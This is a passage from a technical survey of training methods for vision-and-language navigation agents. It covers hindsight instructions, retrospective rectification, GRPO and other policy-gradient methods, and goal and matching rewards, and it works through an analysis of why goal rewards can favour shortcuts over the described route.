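The idea of changing the task to match what the agent did comes from hindsight experience replay, which treats the place an agent reached as if it had been the goal. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that language makes this harder because a program can observe the outcome directly but must infer which instruction the robot's behaviour would have satisfied.

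Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, designed Φ-Nav to do this during training. Each cycle has three stages:

1. The agent moves by a mixture of its own actions and the expert's. It learns from the expert's labels with the original instruction, as in DAgger or scheduled sampling.
2. A seven-billion-parameter vision-language model receives images from the path and writes an instruction for it. The prompt includes one expert path with its human instruction as an example of the style.
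3. The agent learns to predict the actions it took, given the new instruction.

The total loss is:

$$L = L_{\text{expert}} + \lambda L_{\text{hindsight}}, \qquad L_{\text{hindsight}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid v_t, I_H)$$

$v_t$ is the image at step $t$, $I_H$ is the new instruction, and $\lambda$ is an alignment weight meant to reduce the influence of bad descriptions. To calculate it, the program uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space where their similarity can be measured. One part of the score, $S_{\text{coarse}}$, is the similarity between the average of all the images and the whole instruction. The other part uses only the landmark nouns in the instruction, such as "mirror". Let $P$ be the average similarity between each noun and its best-matching image, and $Q$ the average similarity between each image and its best-matching noun. Then:

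$$S_{\text{fine}} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{S_{\text{coarse}} + S_{\text{fine}}}{2}$$

Neither part of the weight depends on the order of the images, so reversing the path would leave the weight unchanged. An instruction that names the right landmarks in the wrong order can therefore still get a high weight, which is a serious flaw in a method meant to teach agents to follow a route.

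Adding Φ-Nav to ETPNav raised success in unseen R2R-CE buildings from 57.2% to 62.6% and SPL from 49.2 to 52.7. On RxR-CE, success rose by only one point, to 55.8%, and nDTW rose from 61.9 to 62.9. Kim and colleagues suggest that accurate descriptions are harder to write for RxR-CE's longer paths. Krantz and colleagues' agent gained only one to two points on R2R-CE. Kim and colleagues' largest gain was in reaching the goal on R2R-CE, but they didn't report nDTW there, so there is no direct evidence that the agent followed the route better.

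Their ablations on R2R-CE show that the quality of the new instructions matters:

| Version of Φ-Nav | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| ETPNav without Φ-Nav | 57.2% | 49.2 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 59.1% | 48.7 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 58.6% | 46.3 |
| Alignment weight without landmark nouns | 61.2% | 51.3 |
| Full alignment weight | 62.6% | 52.7 |
| Full weight, three-billion-parameter writer | 58.1% | 47.3 |
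| Full weight, newer eight-billion-parameter writer | 60.1% | 51.2 |

The alignment weight beat both fixed weights, but its values cluster around 0.3, which Kim and colleagues didn't test as a fixed weight. Part of its advantage could come from a better average weight rather than from distinguishing good descriptions from bad ones. They also didn't compare Φ-Nav with an agent given the same number of machine-written instructions for ordinary routes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the new instructions describing the agent's own deviations.

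A more direct check on a generated instruction is to have an agent follow it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping*. In their system, RSI-Nav, a single model writes instructions for unlabelled paths and then tries to follow them. The system keeps an instruction for training only if the model stops within 3 m of the path's end and its SPL is high enough. Success on unseen R2R-CE rose from 52.9% to 68.6%, well above Φ-Nav, and nDTW on RxR-CE rose from 62.4 to 70.6. However, the paths didn't come from an agent's mistakes, and the filter checks only whether the model reached the end efficiently, so an instruction that led it there by a different route could still pass.

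### Going back to before the mistake

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nipping the Drift in the Bud*, argue that recovery labels can do harm. If the agent has gone wrong, DAgger may teach it to turn round while it is reading "walk straight". They call this instruction-state misalignment. Their system, BudVLN, instead uses Retrospective Rectification, which teaches the agent what it should have done before it went wrong.

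The agent first attempts the instruction by always choosing its most likely action. The attempt counts as a failure if any of the following happens:

- The agent strays more than 3 m from the reference route or faces more than 120 degrees away from the correct direction.
- It reaches no new waypoint for 60 steps.
- It stops more than 3 m from the goal.
- It reaches the goal area but doesn't stop within a grace period.

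After a failure, the program finds the furthest waypoint on the reference route that the agent reached. It returns the agent there, keeps the agent's own history up to that point, and discards everything later. A planner then supplies the correct actions $a_t^*$ for the rest of the episode, and the agent learns to predict them:

$$L_{\text{rect}} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid H, a_{<t}^*)$$

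$H$ is the history the program kept. The weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and decays exponentially, so the decisions just after the return point count most.

He and colleagues describe the planner as finding the best path to the goal, but their pseudocode also gives it the remaining waypoints in order. In the ring, a planner that used only the goal would send the agent from B back through A. Rectification therefore keeps the labels consistent with the instruction only if the planner follows the waypoints.

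The experiments give little support to the claim that recovery labels do harm. The starting model, built with StreamVLN's recipe, succeeded in 57.0% of unseen R2R-CE episodes. Rectification alone raised this to 57.2% and DAgger to 57.1%, so the two methods differed by about two episodes in 1,839. SPL was slightly lower with rectification (50.1) than with DAgger (50.7). DAgger data added 7.5 points in *SimpleVLN*, but another round may have added little here because StreamVLN's recipe normally includes one already.

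Rectification also lacks the practice at finding the way back that DAgger was meant to provide, because every training example begins on the reference route and continues correctly from there. The agent learns from its own histories and concentrates on the decisions that went wrong, but its next unfamiliar mistake will again take it somewhere that training never covered. *AVERT-VLN* (2026) also concentrates on the decision that went wrong, training the agent to prefer a corrected decision over the original one in the same situation. It combines this with human help in recovering during use.

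BudVLN handles successful attempts differently, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against others at the same task. If the first attempt succeeds, the agent makes three more, this time sampling its actions. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and the program converts the four rewards into advantages $A_i$:

$$R_i = S_i\,(2 + k \cdot \mathrm{SPL}_i) - c\,d_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

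$S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the remaining distance to the goal, and $k$ and $c$ are constants. Training makes actions from attempts with above-average rewards more likely and actions from below-average attempts less likely. If all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero. The objective also limits how far the policy can change in one update and penalises large departures from a reference policy.

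Adding GRPO to rectification raised success from 57.2% to 57.6% and SPL from 50.1 to 51.1. The full system's clearest advantage is that it trained in 27 GPU-hours, compared with 114 for DAgger. But the reward contains no term for staying on the route, and the 3 m limit applies only to the first of the four attempts. In the ring, if one attempt reaches E by the described route and another by the shortcut, their SPL scores are 0.25 and 1. The shortcut earns the higher reward, so GRPO reinforces it over the route in the instruction.

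## Reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the goal

BudVLN's reward favours the shortcut in the ring because it includes SPL. The standard goal reward in navigation has no SPL term and gives the agent a reward for every metre it gets closer to the goal, plus a bonus for stopping within 3 m. It can still favour the shortcut because of how reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time.

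### Policy gradients

In student forcing, a planner supplies the correct action wherever the agent goes. Reinforcement learning has no such label. The agent tries an action, and training makes that action more or less likely depending on how the rest of the episode turns out. Most navigation systems do this with a policy gradient:

1. The agent samples each action $a_t$ from its policy until the episode ends, and the program records the reward $r_t$ after each one.
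2. For every step, the program adds up the rewards from then on. This sum is the return, $G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
3. The program subtracts a baseline $b(s_t)$, an estimate of the return the agent usually gets from that state. The difference, $A_t = G_t - b(s_t)$, is the advantage.
4. The program moves the network's weights in the direction $\sum_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I)$. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

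To see why this raises the expected reward, ignore discounting and let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward of a path $\tau$ that the agent takes with probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. Then:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau R(\tau) \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I)\right]$$

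The last step works because the building's layout, which determines where each action leads, doesn't depend on $\theta$. The agent can therefore learn without a map, and the reward can be any number a program can compute from the path. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so $G_t$ can replace $R(\tau)$.

The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to 1. But it makes single updates much less noisy. Suppose an agent chooses each of two doors equally often, and the left one leads to a return of 5 and the right one to 3. Without a baseline, an episode through the right door makes that door more likely, and only the average over many episodes corrects this. With a baseline of 4, the advantages are 1 and −1, so every episode makes the left door more likely.

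In actor-critic methods, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state and supplies the baseline.

### The goal reward

Let $d_t$ be the shortest distance to the goal after $t$ moves. The standard reward for a move is $d_t - d_{t+1}$, the distance gained. Over an episode of $T$ moves, all the distances in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - d_T$$

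The undiscounted total reward is the agent's starting distance from the goal minus its final distance, regardless of the route it takes.

In the ring of five viewpoints, the instruction describes the route A-B-C-D-E. The shortest distances to E from these viewpoints are 4, 8, 8, 4 and 0 m, so the four moves earn −4, 0, 4 and 4. With a bonus of 1 for stopping at E, the total is 5. The shortcut from A to E also earns 5, with 4 for its only move and 1 for stopping.

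With a discount of 0.95, the instructed route earns 3.85 and the shortcut 4.95. The agent on the instructed route loses 4 immediately, at full value, and earns it back later at a reduced value. In general, the discounted sum is:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - \gamma^{T-1} d_T - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} d_t$$

The last term penalizes the agent for every step it spends away from the goal, and the penalty grows with the distance. A route that first leads away from the goal therefore gets a larger total penalty than one that leads straight to it.

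The shortcut also earns more if the agent has followed the instruction to B. Continuing from there through C and D earns 8.27, while turning back and taking the shortcut earns 8.70. The route with the higher discounted reward is therefore the one a goal expert would choose at both viewpoints where the choice of route matters.

Changing the reward for each move to $d_t - \gamma d_{t+1}$ would fix most of this. The distances would then cancel even with discounting, so both routes would earn 4 for their moves. The shortcut would still earn slightly more in total because its bonus arrives sooner (0.95 compared with 0.81).

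This matters on datasets such as Room-for-Room and RxR, where the described route often isn't the shortest one, but not on Room-to-Room, where all the routes are shortest paths.

### Combining imitation and reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is hard to start from scratch. A policy that picks at random among five actions gets six decisions in a row right about once in 15,600 attempts. Researchers have therefore nearly always combined reinforcement learning with imitation.

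*Look Before You Leap* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to use reinforcement learning on Room-to-Room. It followed MIXER, a method Ranzato and colleagues introduced in the paper that named exposure bias. MIXER uses the cross-entropy loss for the first $k$ actions of a sequence and a reward for the rest, and lowers $k$ as training goes on. The agent therefore starts each episode on the correct route and has to complete a growing share of it alone. The agent succeeded in 25.3% of test episodes, compared with 20.4% for Anderson and colleagues' agent.

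Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, trained on both signals throughout. For every instruction, their panoramic agent makes two separate trips with the same network. On one, the teacher moves it along the shortest path and it learns from the teacher's actions, as in teacher forcing. On the other, it samples its own actions and learns from rewards with an actor-critic method. The loss is a weighted sum:

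$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{IL}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the reinforcement loss, $L_{\mathrm{IL}}$ is the imitation loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the imitation loss. The reward for each move is how much closer it brings the agent to the goal, and the final reward is 3 if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal and −3 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Training | Seen: success, SPL | Unseen: success, SPL | Unseen: path length |
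|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.4%, 0.46 | 43.6%, 0.40 | 9.15 m |
| Reinforcement only | 22.0%, 0.03 | 24.0%, 0.03 | 73.8 m |
| Both | 55.3%, 0.53 | 46.5%, 0.43 | 9.37 m |

The agent trained only by reinforcement seems to have hardly ever stopped. Tan and colleagues end each episode after 35 actions, and 35 moves of about 2.1 m add up to 73.8 m. The reward may explain this, because early in training almost every stop is in the wrong place and immediately loses the agent 3 points. Even if running out of time also loses 3 points, a discount of 0.9 reduces that penalty to less than 0.1 over 35 steps. Imitation solves this problem because every demonstration ends with a stop.

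When Tan and colleagues added reinforcement learning to imitation learning, the success rate rose by 6.9 percentage points in seen buildings and 2.9 in unseen ones. The gain in unseen buildings is about two standard errors, and they also used the success rate in those buildings to decide when to stop training. They then trained on machine-written instructions in artificially altered buildings, which added another 5.7 points.

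Tan and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the teacher takes the shortest path, which "is not guaranteed to satisfy the instruction", and that reinforcement learning overcomes these misleading actions. This argument has two problems. Room-to-Room's reference routes are shortest paths, so a teacher that follows the shortest path from the start of the route normally gives labels that match the instruction. Where the labels and the instruction do differ, the reward can't correct the teacher, because it also measures only the distance to the goal. With Tan and colleagues' settings, the instructed route in the ring earns 4.12 and the shortcut earns 6.70.

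The gain more likely came from the agent practising on paths it had chosen itself and from the reward matching the score used in evaluation. The experiment can't separate these two effects because it didn't include a student-forced agent, which would have had the practice without the reward. Tan and colleagues also didn't measure how closely the agents followed the described route.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

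GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts. As in BudVLN, the agent tries the same instruction $G$ times, and the advantage $A_i$ of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every action in the attempt gets this advantage.

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in magnitude. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If seven succeed, each success gets 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

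Each action then contributes an amount $m_{i,t}$ to the objective. The program clips this amount at a limit that depends on whether the attempt was better or worse than average:

$$m_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i \cdot \min(\rho_{i,t},\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \\ A_i \cdot \max(\rho_{i,t},\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } A_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average contribution over the group's attempts, minus a penalty:

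$$J = \operatorname{mean}_i\left[\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t m_{i,t}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$T_i$ is the number of actions in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective further, which limits how much a single batch changes the policy. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy before reinforcement learning.

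GRPO's division by the standard deviation favours shortcuts because it removes the size of the differences in reward. Suppose four attempts in the ring all reach E, two by the instructed route and two by the shortcut. If the reward is SPL, the instructed attempts get 0.25 and the others 1, which gives advantages of −1 and 1. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were 0.99 and 1. Once an agent succeeds every time, even a tiny bonus for short paths determines the whole update.

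The other detail is the factor $1/T_i$, which spreads an attempt's credit over its actions. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, point out that this gives each action in a short success more credit and each action in a long failure less blame. In the ring, the shortcut takes two actions and the instructed route takes five, counting the stop, so each action on the shortcut gets 2.5 times as much credit when the reward is the same for both.

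Li and colleagues' system, NavGRPO, leaves out both divisions. On Room-to-Room, it achieved 81.9% success in unseen buildings, compared with 80.2% for standard GRPO. The improvement might come from penalizing long, wandering failures more heavily. It can't come from avoiding shortcuts, because the routes described in Room-to-Room are already the shortest.

### Rewards for whole episodes

NavGRPO starts from an agent trained by imitation on the ScaleVLN data. Its reward for an attempt is:

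$$R = e^{-d^2/2\epsilon^2}\,\mathbb{1}(d < \epsilon) - 0.25 \cdot \frac{\max(L - L^*, 0)}{L^*}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance to the goal, $\epsilon$ is the success threshold, $L$ is the length of the agent's path, and $L^*$ is the length of the shortest path. The reward therefore reintroduces the preference for short paths that Li and colleagues removed from the algorithm. In the ring, the shortcut receives a reward of 1, the instructed route receives 0.25, and stopping immediately at A receives 0.

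NavGRPO also scales the credit for each move by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal. In an attempt on the instructed route, the first move, from A to B, gets no credit if the attempt's advantage is positive and twice the usual penalty if it is negative.

| Training | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.4% | 70.0 |
| Reinforcement only | 64.3% | 59.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 81.3% | 72.1 |
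| Full NavGRPO | 81.9% | 72.7 |

The full version returns to imitation learning for instructions on which all eight attempts failed. Reinforcement learning alone did far better than in Tan and colleagues' experiment, probably because this network had already learned about images and language from other data.

Li and colleagues also tried older algorithms on the same imitation-trained agent. A basic policy gradient gave 79.3%, an actor-critic method 79.7%, and PPO, which combines a critic with the clipping described above, 80.0%. These methods used rewards for single steps, while NavGRPO used a reward for the whole path, so differences in the results may not be due to the algorithm alone.

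In the most interesting test, the agents had to take the action they rated least likely at each of the first three steps. Success fell to 74.2% for the imitation-trained agent and 75.4% for NavGRPO, so reinforcement learning barely improved the chance of recovering. But SPL was 47.8 for the imitation-trained agent and 62.7 for NavGRPO, because NavGRPO took a much shorter path to the goal after getting lost. Li and colleagues measured neither nDTW nor CLS, so it is unknown whether NavGRPO returned to the described route or cut across to the goal.

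Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ETP-R1*, trained a waypoint-choosing agent for continuous environments in three stages. The agent first learned to predict the next waypoint and missing words on about three million instructions, most of them machine-written. It then trained with DAgger on 90% of each benchmark's training data and with GRPO on the remaining 10%, making eight attempts per instruction. For R2R-CE, the reward is:

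$$R = \mathbb{1}(d < 1.5) + \mathrm{SPL} - d/6$$

In the ring, this gives 2 for the shortcut and 1.25 for the instructed route. Ye and colleagues used a different reward for RxR-CE because ordinary SPL would encourage shortcuts there. Their reward includes nDTW and replaces the shortest distance in SPL with the length of the reference route. If this version of SPL is capped at 1 in the usual way, both routes in the ring score 1, so only the nDTW terms reward the agent for staying on the instructed route.

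GRPO raised success from 63% to 65% on R2R-CE and from 58.3% to 59.9% on RxR-CE, where nDTW rose from 63.8 to 65.3. The R2R-CE gain is only slightly more than one standard error. It was also sensitive to dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and makes the eight attempts more varied. Disabling dropout while the agent sampled its attempts reduced success from 65.4% to 63.8%. Ye and colleagues didn't compare GRPO with DAgger training on the same last 10% of the data, so some of the improvement may come from the new instructions rather than the reward.

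*SimpleVLN* reports larger gains with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. After imitation and DAgger, its models were trained with reinforcement learning on new tasks in the training buildings. A program picked a start and a goal in different rooms, and another model wrote the instruction. The table shows the results for the same four-billion-parameter model in unseen buildings. The SPL reward in the second row is the length of the reference path divided by the length walked, or 0 for a failure.

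| Training | R2R-CE success, SPL | RxR-CE success, SPL | RxR-CE nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 65.4%, 58.8 | 63.4%, 54.1 | 66.5 |
| GRPO with SPL reward | 68.9%, 63.1 | 67.7%, 58.3 | 67.3 |
| GRPO with binary reward | 70.1%, 65.6 | 71.0%, 62.1 | 68.4 |
| DAPO with binary reward | 71.5%, 65.3 | 73.7%, 64.0 | 69.4 |

The binary reward did better than the SPL reward on every measure in the table, including SPL. Dividing by the standard deviation could explain this. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the SPL reward still produces a full-sized update, based only on differences in path length. The binary reward produces no update for such a group, so the agent learns only from instructions on which it sometimes fails.

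DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which all attempts got the same result and lets the probability of good actions rise faster. It performed even better, although *SimpleVLN* doesn't attribute the improvement to the algorithm alone. With larger batches and 16 attempts per instruction, the same model reached 73.8% and 75.1%.

On R2R-CE, GRPO with the binary reward improved the agent's stopping but not its ability to find the goal. The share of episodes in which the agent came within 3 m of the goal at any point fell slightly, from 74.3% to 73.1%, but the agent stopped successfully in 96% of those episodes, up from 88%. DAPO improved both rates.

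### Rewards for single steps

Standard GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes five correct moves and then stops in the wrong room, all six actions become less likely. Per-step rewards can distinguish the correct moves from the wrong stop, but they also make the distance to the goal a factor in every decision.

*SeeNav-Agent* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a step a reward of 1 if it brings the agent closer to the target or brings the target into view, and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for impossible moves. The program then compares each step with 15 others chosen at random from the whole batch, so the steps compared can come from different buildings and instructions. The total advantage is the usual episode advantage plus half the step advantage.

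On continuous Room-to-Room, the new method raised a three-billion-parameter model's success rate to 39.1%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary GRPO. But both agents received visual aids based on the simulator's knowledge of the scene, including a box around the target and an arrow pointing to it, so they had little need for the instruction. Without the aids, the new method reached 24.6%, and its results varied by about 10 points between runs.

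TAMP-Nav, the system that Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Embodied-Navigator*, chooses where to go by pointing at a pixel in one of four camera images. At each step it samples four candidate pixels, and the program scores all of them. The reward for approaching the target is:

$$r = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\Delta d}} - 1$$

$\Delta d$ is the distance gained, and the reward lies between −1 and 1. The model also earns rewards for stopping near the goal, avoiding obstacles, using written reasoning only where it helps, and producing valid output. The program standardises each step's total reward against the four candidates. It then adds an advantage for the whole episode, based on success, SPL and how rarely the model used written reasoning.

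In the ring, the approach reward is −0.96 for moving from A to B and 0.96 for moving from A to E. With the ordinary goal reward, the return at A includes what the agent later earns for regaining the lost distance. Here, the step's advantage compares only the candidates at A, so later rewards cannot offset the penalty for the correct first move, and the comparison favours the shortcut even without discounting. This assumes that $d$ is the shortest distance to the goal. Feng and colleagues call it the "expert geodesic distance" without defining it. If they measure it along the expert's route, the reward would favour the instructed path instead.

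Reinforcement learning raised TAMP-Nav's success rate from 55.7% to 66.2% on R2R-CE and from 52.4% to 65.7% on RxR-CE. The episode advantage alone raised it to 59.3% and 58.4%, and adding the step advantage raised it to 63.4% and 62.6%, so the step rewards contributed much of the gain. The rest of the gain came from a sampling scheme that, early in training, usually carries out the candidate with the best step reward.

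*VLN-R1* (2025) also uses GRPO, but its reward depends on whether the model's actions match the expert's, according to Feng and colleagues. Matches on earlier actions count more, and this exponentially decaying weight produced 30.2% success on continuous Room-to-Room, compared with 25.0% when all actions had equal weight. Ye and colleagues describe this training as open-loop, because the model answers from recorded data without observing where its actions would have led. Although it uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, the training is closer to teacher forcing than to student forcing, and it gives the agent no practice in places that its own mistakes lead to.

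*ActiveVLN* (2025) criticises this reliance on expert paths. Its model learns by moving through the simulator over many steps and needs no expert trajectories for reinforcement learning, so the reward can't measure agreement with a reference route.

### Route fidelity after training on the goal

| System | What the reward measures | Refers to the described route? | Route fidelity reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
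| Tan and colleagues | Distance gained, correct stop | No | No |
| *VLN-R1* | Agreement with the expert's actions | Indirectly | No |
| *ActiveVLN* | Results of the agent's own attempts | No | nDTW on RxR-CE |
| ETP-R1, on R2R-CE | Success, SPL, final distance | No | No |
| ETP-R1, on RxR-CE | nDTW, path length, final distance | Yes | nDTW on RxR-CE |
| *SimpleVLN* | Success | No | nDTW on RxR-CE |
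| NavGRPO | Final distance, path length, progress | No | No |
| SeeNav-Agent | Success, progress, target in view | No | No |
| TAMP-Nav | Success, SPL, progress, correct stop | Probably not | nDTW on RxR-CE |

*SimpleVLN* lists an nDTW of 58.1 for ActiveVLN on RxR-CE, but there is no matching score from before reinforcement learning. Only *SimpleVLN* and Feng and colleagues therefore show how a goal reward changed route fidelity on routes that often avoid the shortest path, and nDTW rose in every case.

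nDTW could have risen simply because the agent succeeded more often, since an agent that reaches the end of a route covers more of it. A rough calculation can test this. If successful and failed paths each kept their previous average nDTW and only the number of successes changed, the rise in nDTW would equal the rise in success rate times the gap between the two averages. The last column of the table shows how large that gap would have to be.

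| Model | Success before, after | nDTW before, after | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleVLN*, Qwen3-VL 4B | 63.4%, 75.1% | 66.5, 71.5 | 43 points |
| *SimpleVLN*, Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.2%, 76.4% | 66.2, 77.4 | 92 points |
| *SimpleVLN*, Qwen3.5 4B | 65.6%, 79.2% | 67.8, 80.3 | 92 points |
| *SimpleVLN*, Qwen3.5 9B | 64.0%, 80.1% | 67.0, 79.8 | 80 points |
| TAMP-Nav | 52.4%, 65.7% | 62.1, 72.4 | 77 points |

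A gap of 43 points is plausible. A gap of 92 is implausible because successful paths would have to match the reference almost perfectly and failed ones hardly at all, and a failed path normally still begins on the route. In at least four of the five models, the paths themselves must therefore have moved closer to the described routes.

A reward that ignores the route can have this effect because the agent has no map. In a new building, the instruction is its main source of information about where the goal is, and it would need to know what lies beyond the walls to take a shortcut. In a training building, it can discover a shortcut by chance over repeated attempts and learn to take it, but that knowledge is of little use elsewhere. Following the instruction can therefore be the most reliable way to earn the reward.

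Less wandering would also raise nDTW, even if the agent had not become better at following instructions. An average can also hide shortcuts on the minority of routes where they are advantageous. Neither *SimpleVLN* nor Feng and colleagues report nDTW separately for the routes that depart furthest from the shortest path, where a goal reward conflicts most with the instruction.

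## Rewards for matching the instruction to the path taken

A matching reward comes from a learned model that scores how well the agent's path fits the instruction. Unlike a goal reward, it can favour an agent that followed the instruction over one that reached the same place another way. It also needs no reference route to score a path, so it can work in buildings where nobody has recorded one.

### Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching

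Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, added a matching reward to the goal reward on Room-to-Room. They call the scoring model a matching critic. It has a different job from the critic in actor-critic methods. The matching critic has the same kind of design as a network that writes an instruction for a path, but it calculates how probable a given instruction would be as a description of that path. Training works like this:

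1. The critic trains on the human-written instructions and their reference routes. It learns to predict each word from the route and the words before it. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. The agent learns the demonstrated actions by imitation, which gives it a reasonable policy to start from.
3. The agent samples a path of its own, of at most 10 actions.
4. The critic calculates the probability of the human instruction given that path, adjusted for the instruction's length.
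5. The program multiplies this score by a weight $\delta$, adds it to the goal reward, and updates the policy with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient.

The number that multiplies each action's gradient is:

$$A_t = R_{\text{goal}}(t) + \delta\, R_{\text{match}}(X, \tau)$$

$R_{\text{goal}}(t)$ is the discounted goal reward from step $t$ onwards, $X$ is the instruction, and $\tau$ is the whole path. Every action on the path gets the same matching score, so the score can't show which turn was wrong.

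The length adjustment matters because the probability of a whole instruction is tiny. If each of 29 words has a probability of 0.5, the instruction has a probability of about two in a billion. *Vision-Language Navigation Policy Learning and Adaptation*, a later journal version by Wang, Huang and colleagues, defines the score as the average log-probability per word, which can't be above zero. But both versions report scores such as 0.53, which are presumably the exponential of that average, a typical probability per word. Training probably also uses the positive score, since another part of the method multiplies an imitation loss by it, and a negative multiplier would teach the agent to avoid the paths it should copy.

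With a positive score and no baseline in the formula, the critic makes every sampled action more likely, so the updates are noisy.

The matching reward is also small compared with the goal reward. Wang and colleagues set its weight $\delta$ to 2. The matching scores they report range from 0.17, for a path that ended 19.6 m from the goal, to 0.54. The highest- and lowest-scoring paths therefore differ by 0.74 in reward, which is what an agent earns by moving 0.74 m closer to the goal.

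In the ring, the instructed route earns 3.85 from the goal reward and the shortcut earns 4.95. To offset this, the critic would have to score the instructed route 0.55 higher than the shortcut, which is more than the range of the printed scores. If the agent has already followed the instruction to B, a score difference of 0.22 is enough to make continuing worth more than turning back. The critic could therefore keep an agent on the instructed route more easily than it could get the agent to choose that route at the start. This choice does not arise in Room-to-Room, because its instructed routes are shortest paths.

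### How much the critic added

Wang and colleagues removed the two rewards one after the other. All versions use panoramic actions and the same machine-written extra training data.

| Training | Seen: success | Unseen: success | Unseen: oracle success | Unseen: path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 66.9% | 37.7% | 46.5% | 14.8 m |
| With goal reward | 67.6% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 15.0 m |
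| With goal and matching rewards | 67.4% | 42.5% | 51.9% | 14.8 m |

Reinforcement learning added 4.8 percentage points in unseen buildings, with 2.9 from the goal reward and 1.9 from the matching reward. The goal reward's gain is about two standard errors and the matching reward's about 1.3, even if all 2,349 episodes are treated as independent. Wang and colleagues report one result for each version, with no spread over repeated runs, and they tuned the settings on the validation sets. The matching reward's gain could therefore be due to chance.

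On the test set, the full agent succeeded in 43.1% of episodes, compared with 35.0% for Speaker-Follower. If the validation results are a guide, most of that lead can't have come from the critic. On validation, the full agent led Speaker-Follower by 7 points, and a better attention mechanism accounted for 2 of them before any reinforcement learning.

Neither reward made much difference in seen buildings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the matching reward helps more in unseen buildings because these need more supervision, but the agent trained only in seen buildings, so it received no supervision in unseen ones. A simpler explanation is that imitation had already taught the agent most of what it could learn about the seen buildings, and the rewards mainly taught it habits that carried over to new ones.

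The journal version gives a second estimate. Wang and colleagues first trained the agent on a weighted sum of imitation and reinforcement objectives, as Tan and colleagues had done, then fine-tuned it with each reward.

| Reward in fine-tuning | Seen: success | Unseen: success | Unseen: path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.4% | 44.5% | 12.2 m |
| Goal | 56.6% | 46.7% | 14.7 m |
| Matching | 48.3% | 41.8% | 9.4 m |
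| Both | 57.4% | 48.1% | 14.6 m |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding the matching reward to the goal reward improved the agent's performance by 1.4 points in unseen buildings. Training on the matching reward alone lowered performance by 10.1 points in seen buildings and 2.7 in unseen ones, and they describe such training as unstable.

The agent trained on the matching reward alone also took much shorter paths, close to the 9.5 m average of the reference routes. The critic had trained only on reference routes, so it may have given higher scores to paths of a typical length, whether or not they went to the right place.

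### Self-supervised imitation learning

The critic can also choose which paths an agent should copy. In self-supervised imitation learning, the agent makes ten attempts at an instruction, and the program stores the one with the highest matching score. The agent then learns to repeat the actions $\hat a_t$ of the stored path:

$$L = -R_{\text{match}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat a_t \mid s_t, I)$$

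This method needs neither a reference route nor a goal. When the agent practised this way on the training instructions, its success rate on the test set hardly changed (43.0%), but its average path shortened from 15.2 m to 12.0 m and SPL rose from 35 to 38.

Wang and colleagues then let the agent practise in the test buildings, on the test instructions, without giving it the goals. Success rose to 60.5% and SPL to 59. They state that this result isn't directly comparable with others, because normally an agent has never been in the building and gets one attempt at each instruction. Here the agent had already trained on ten attempts at the instructions later used to score it. Each test route also has three instructions, so a good path found for one could help with the other two.

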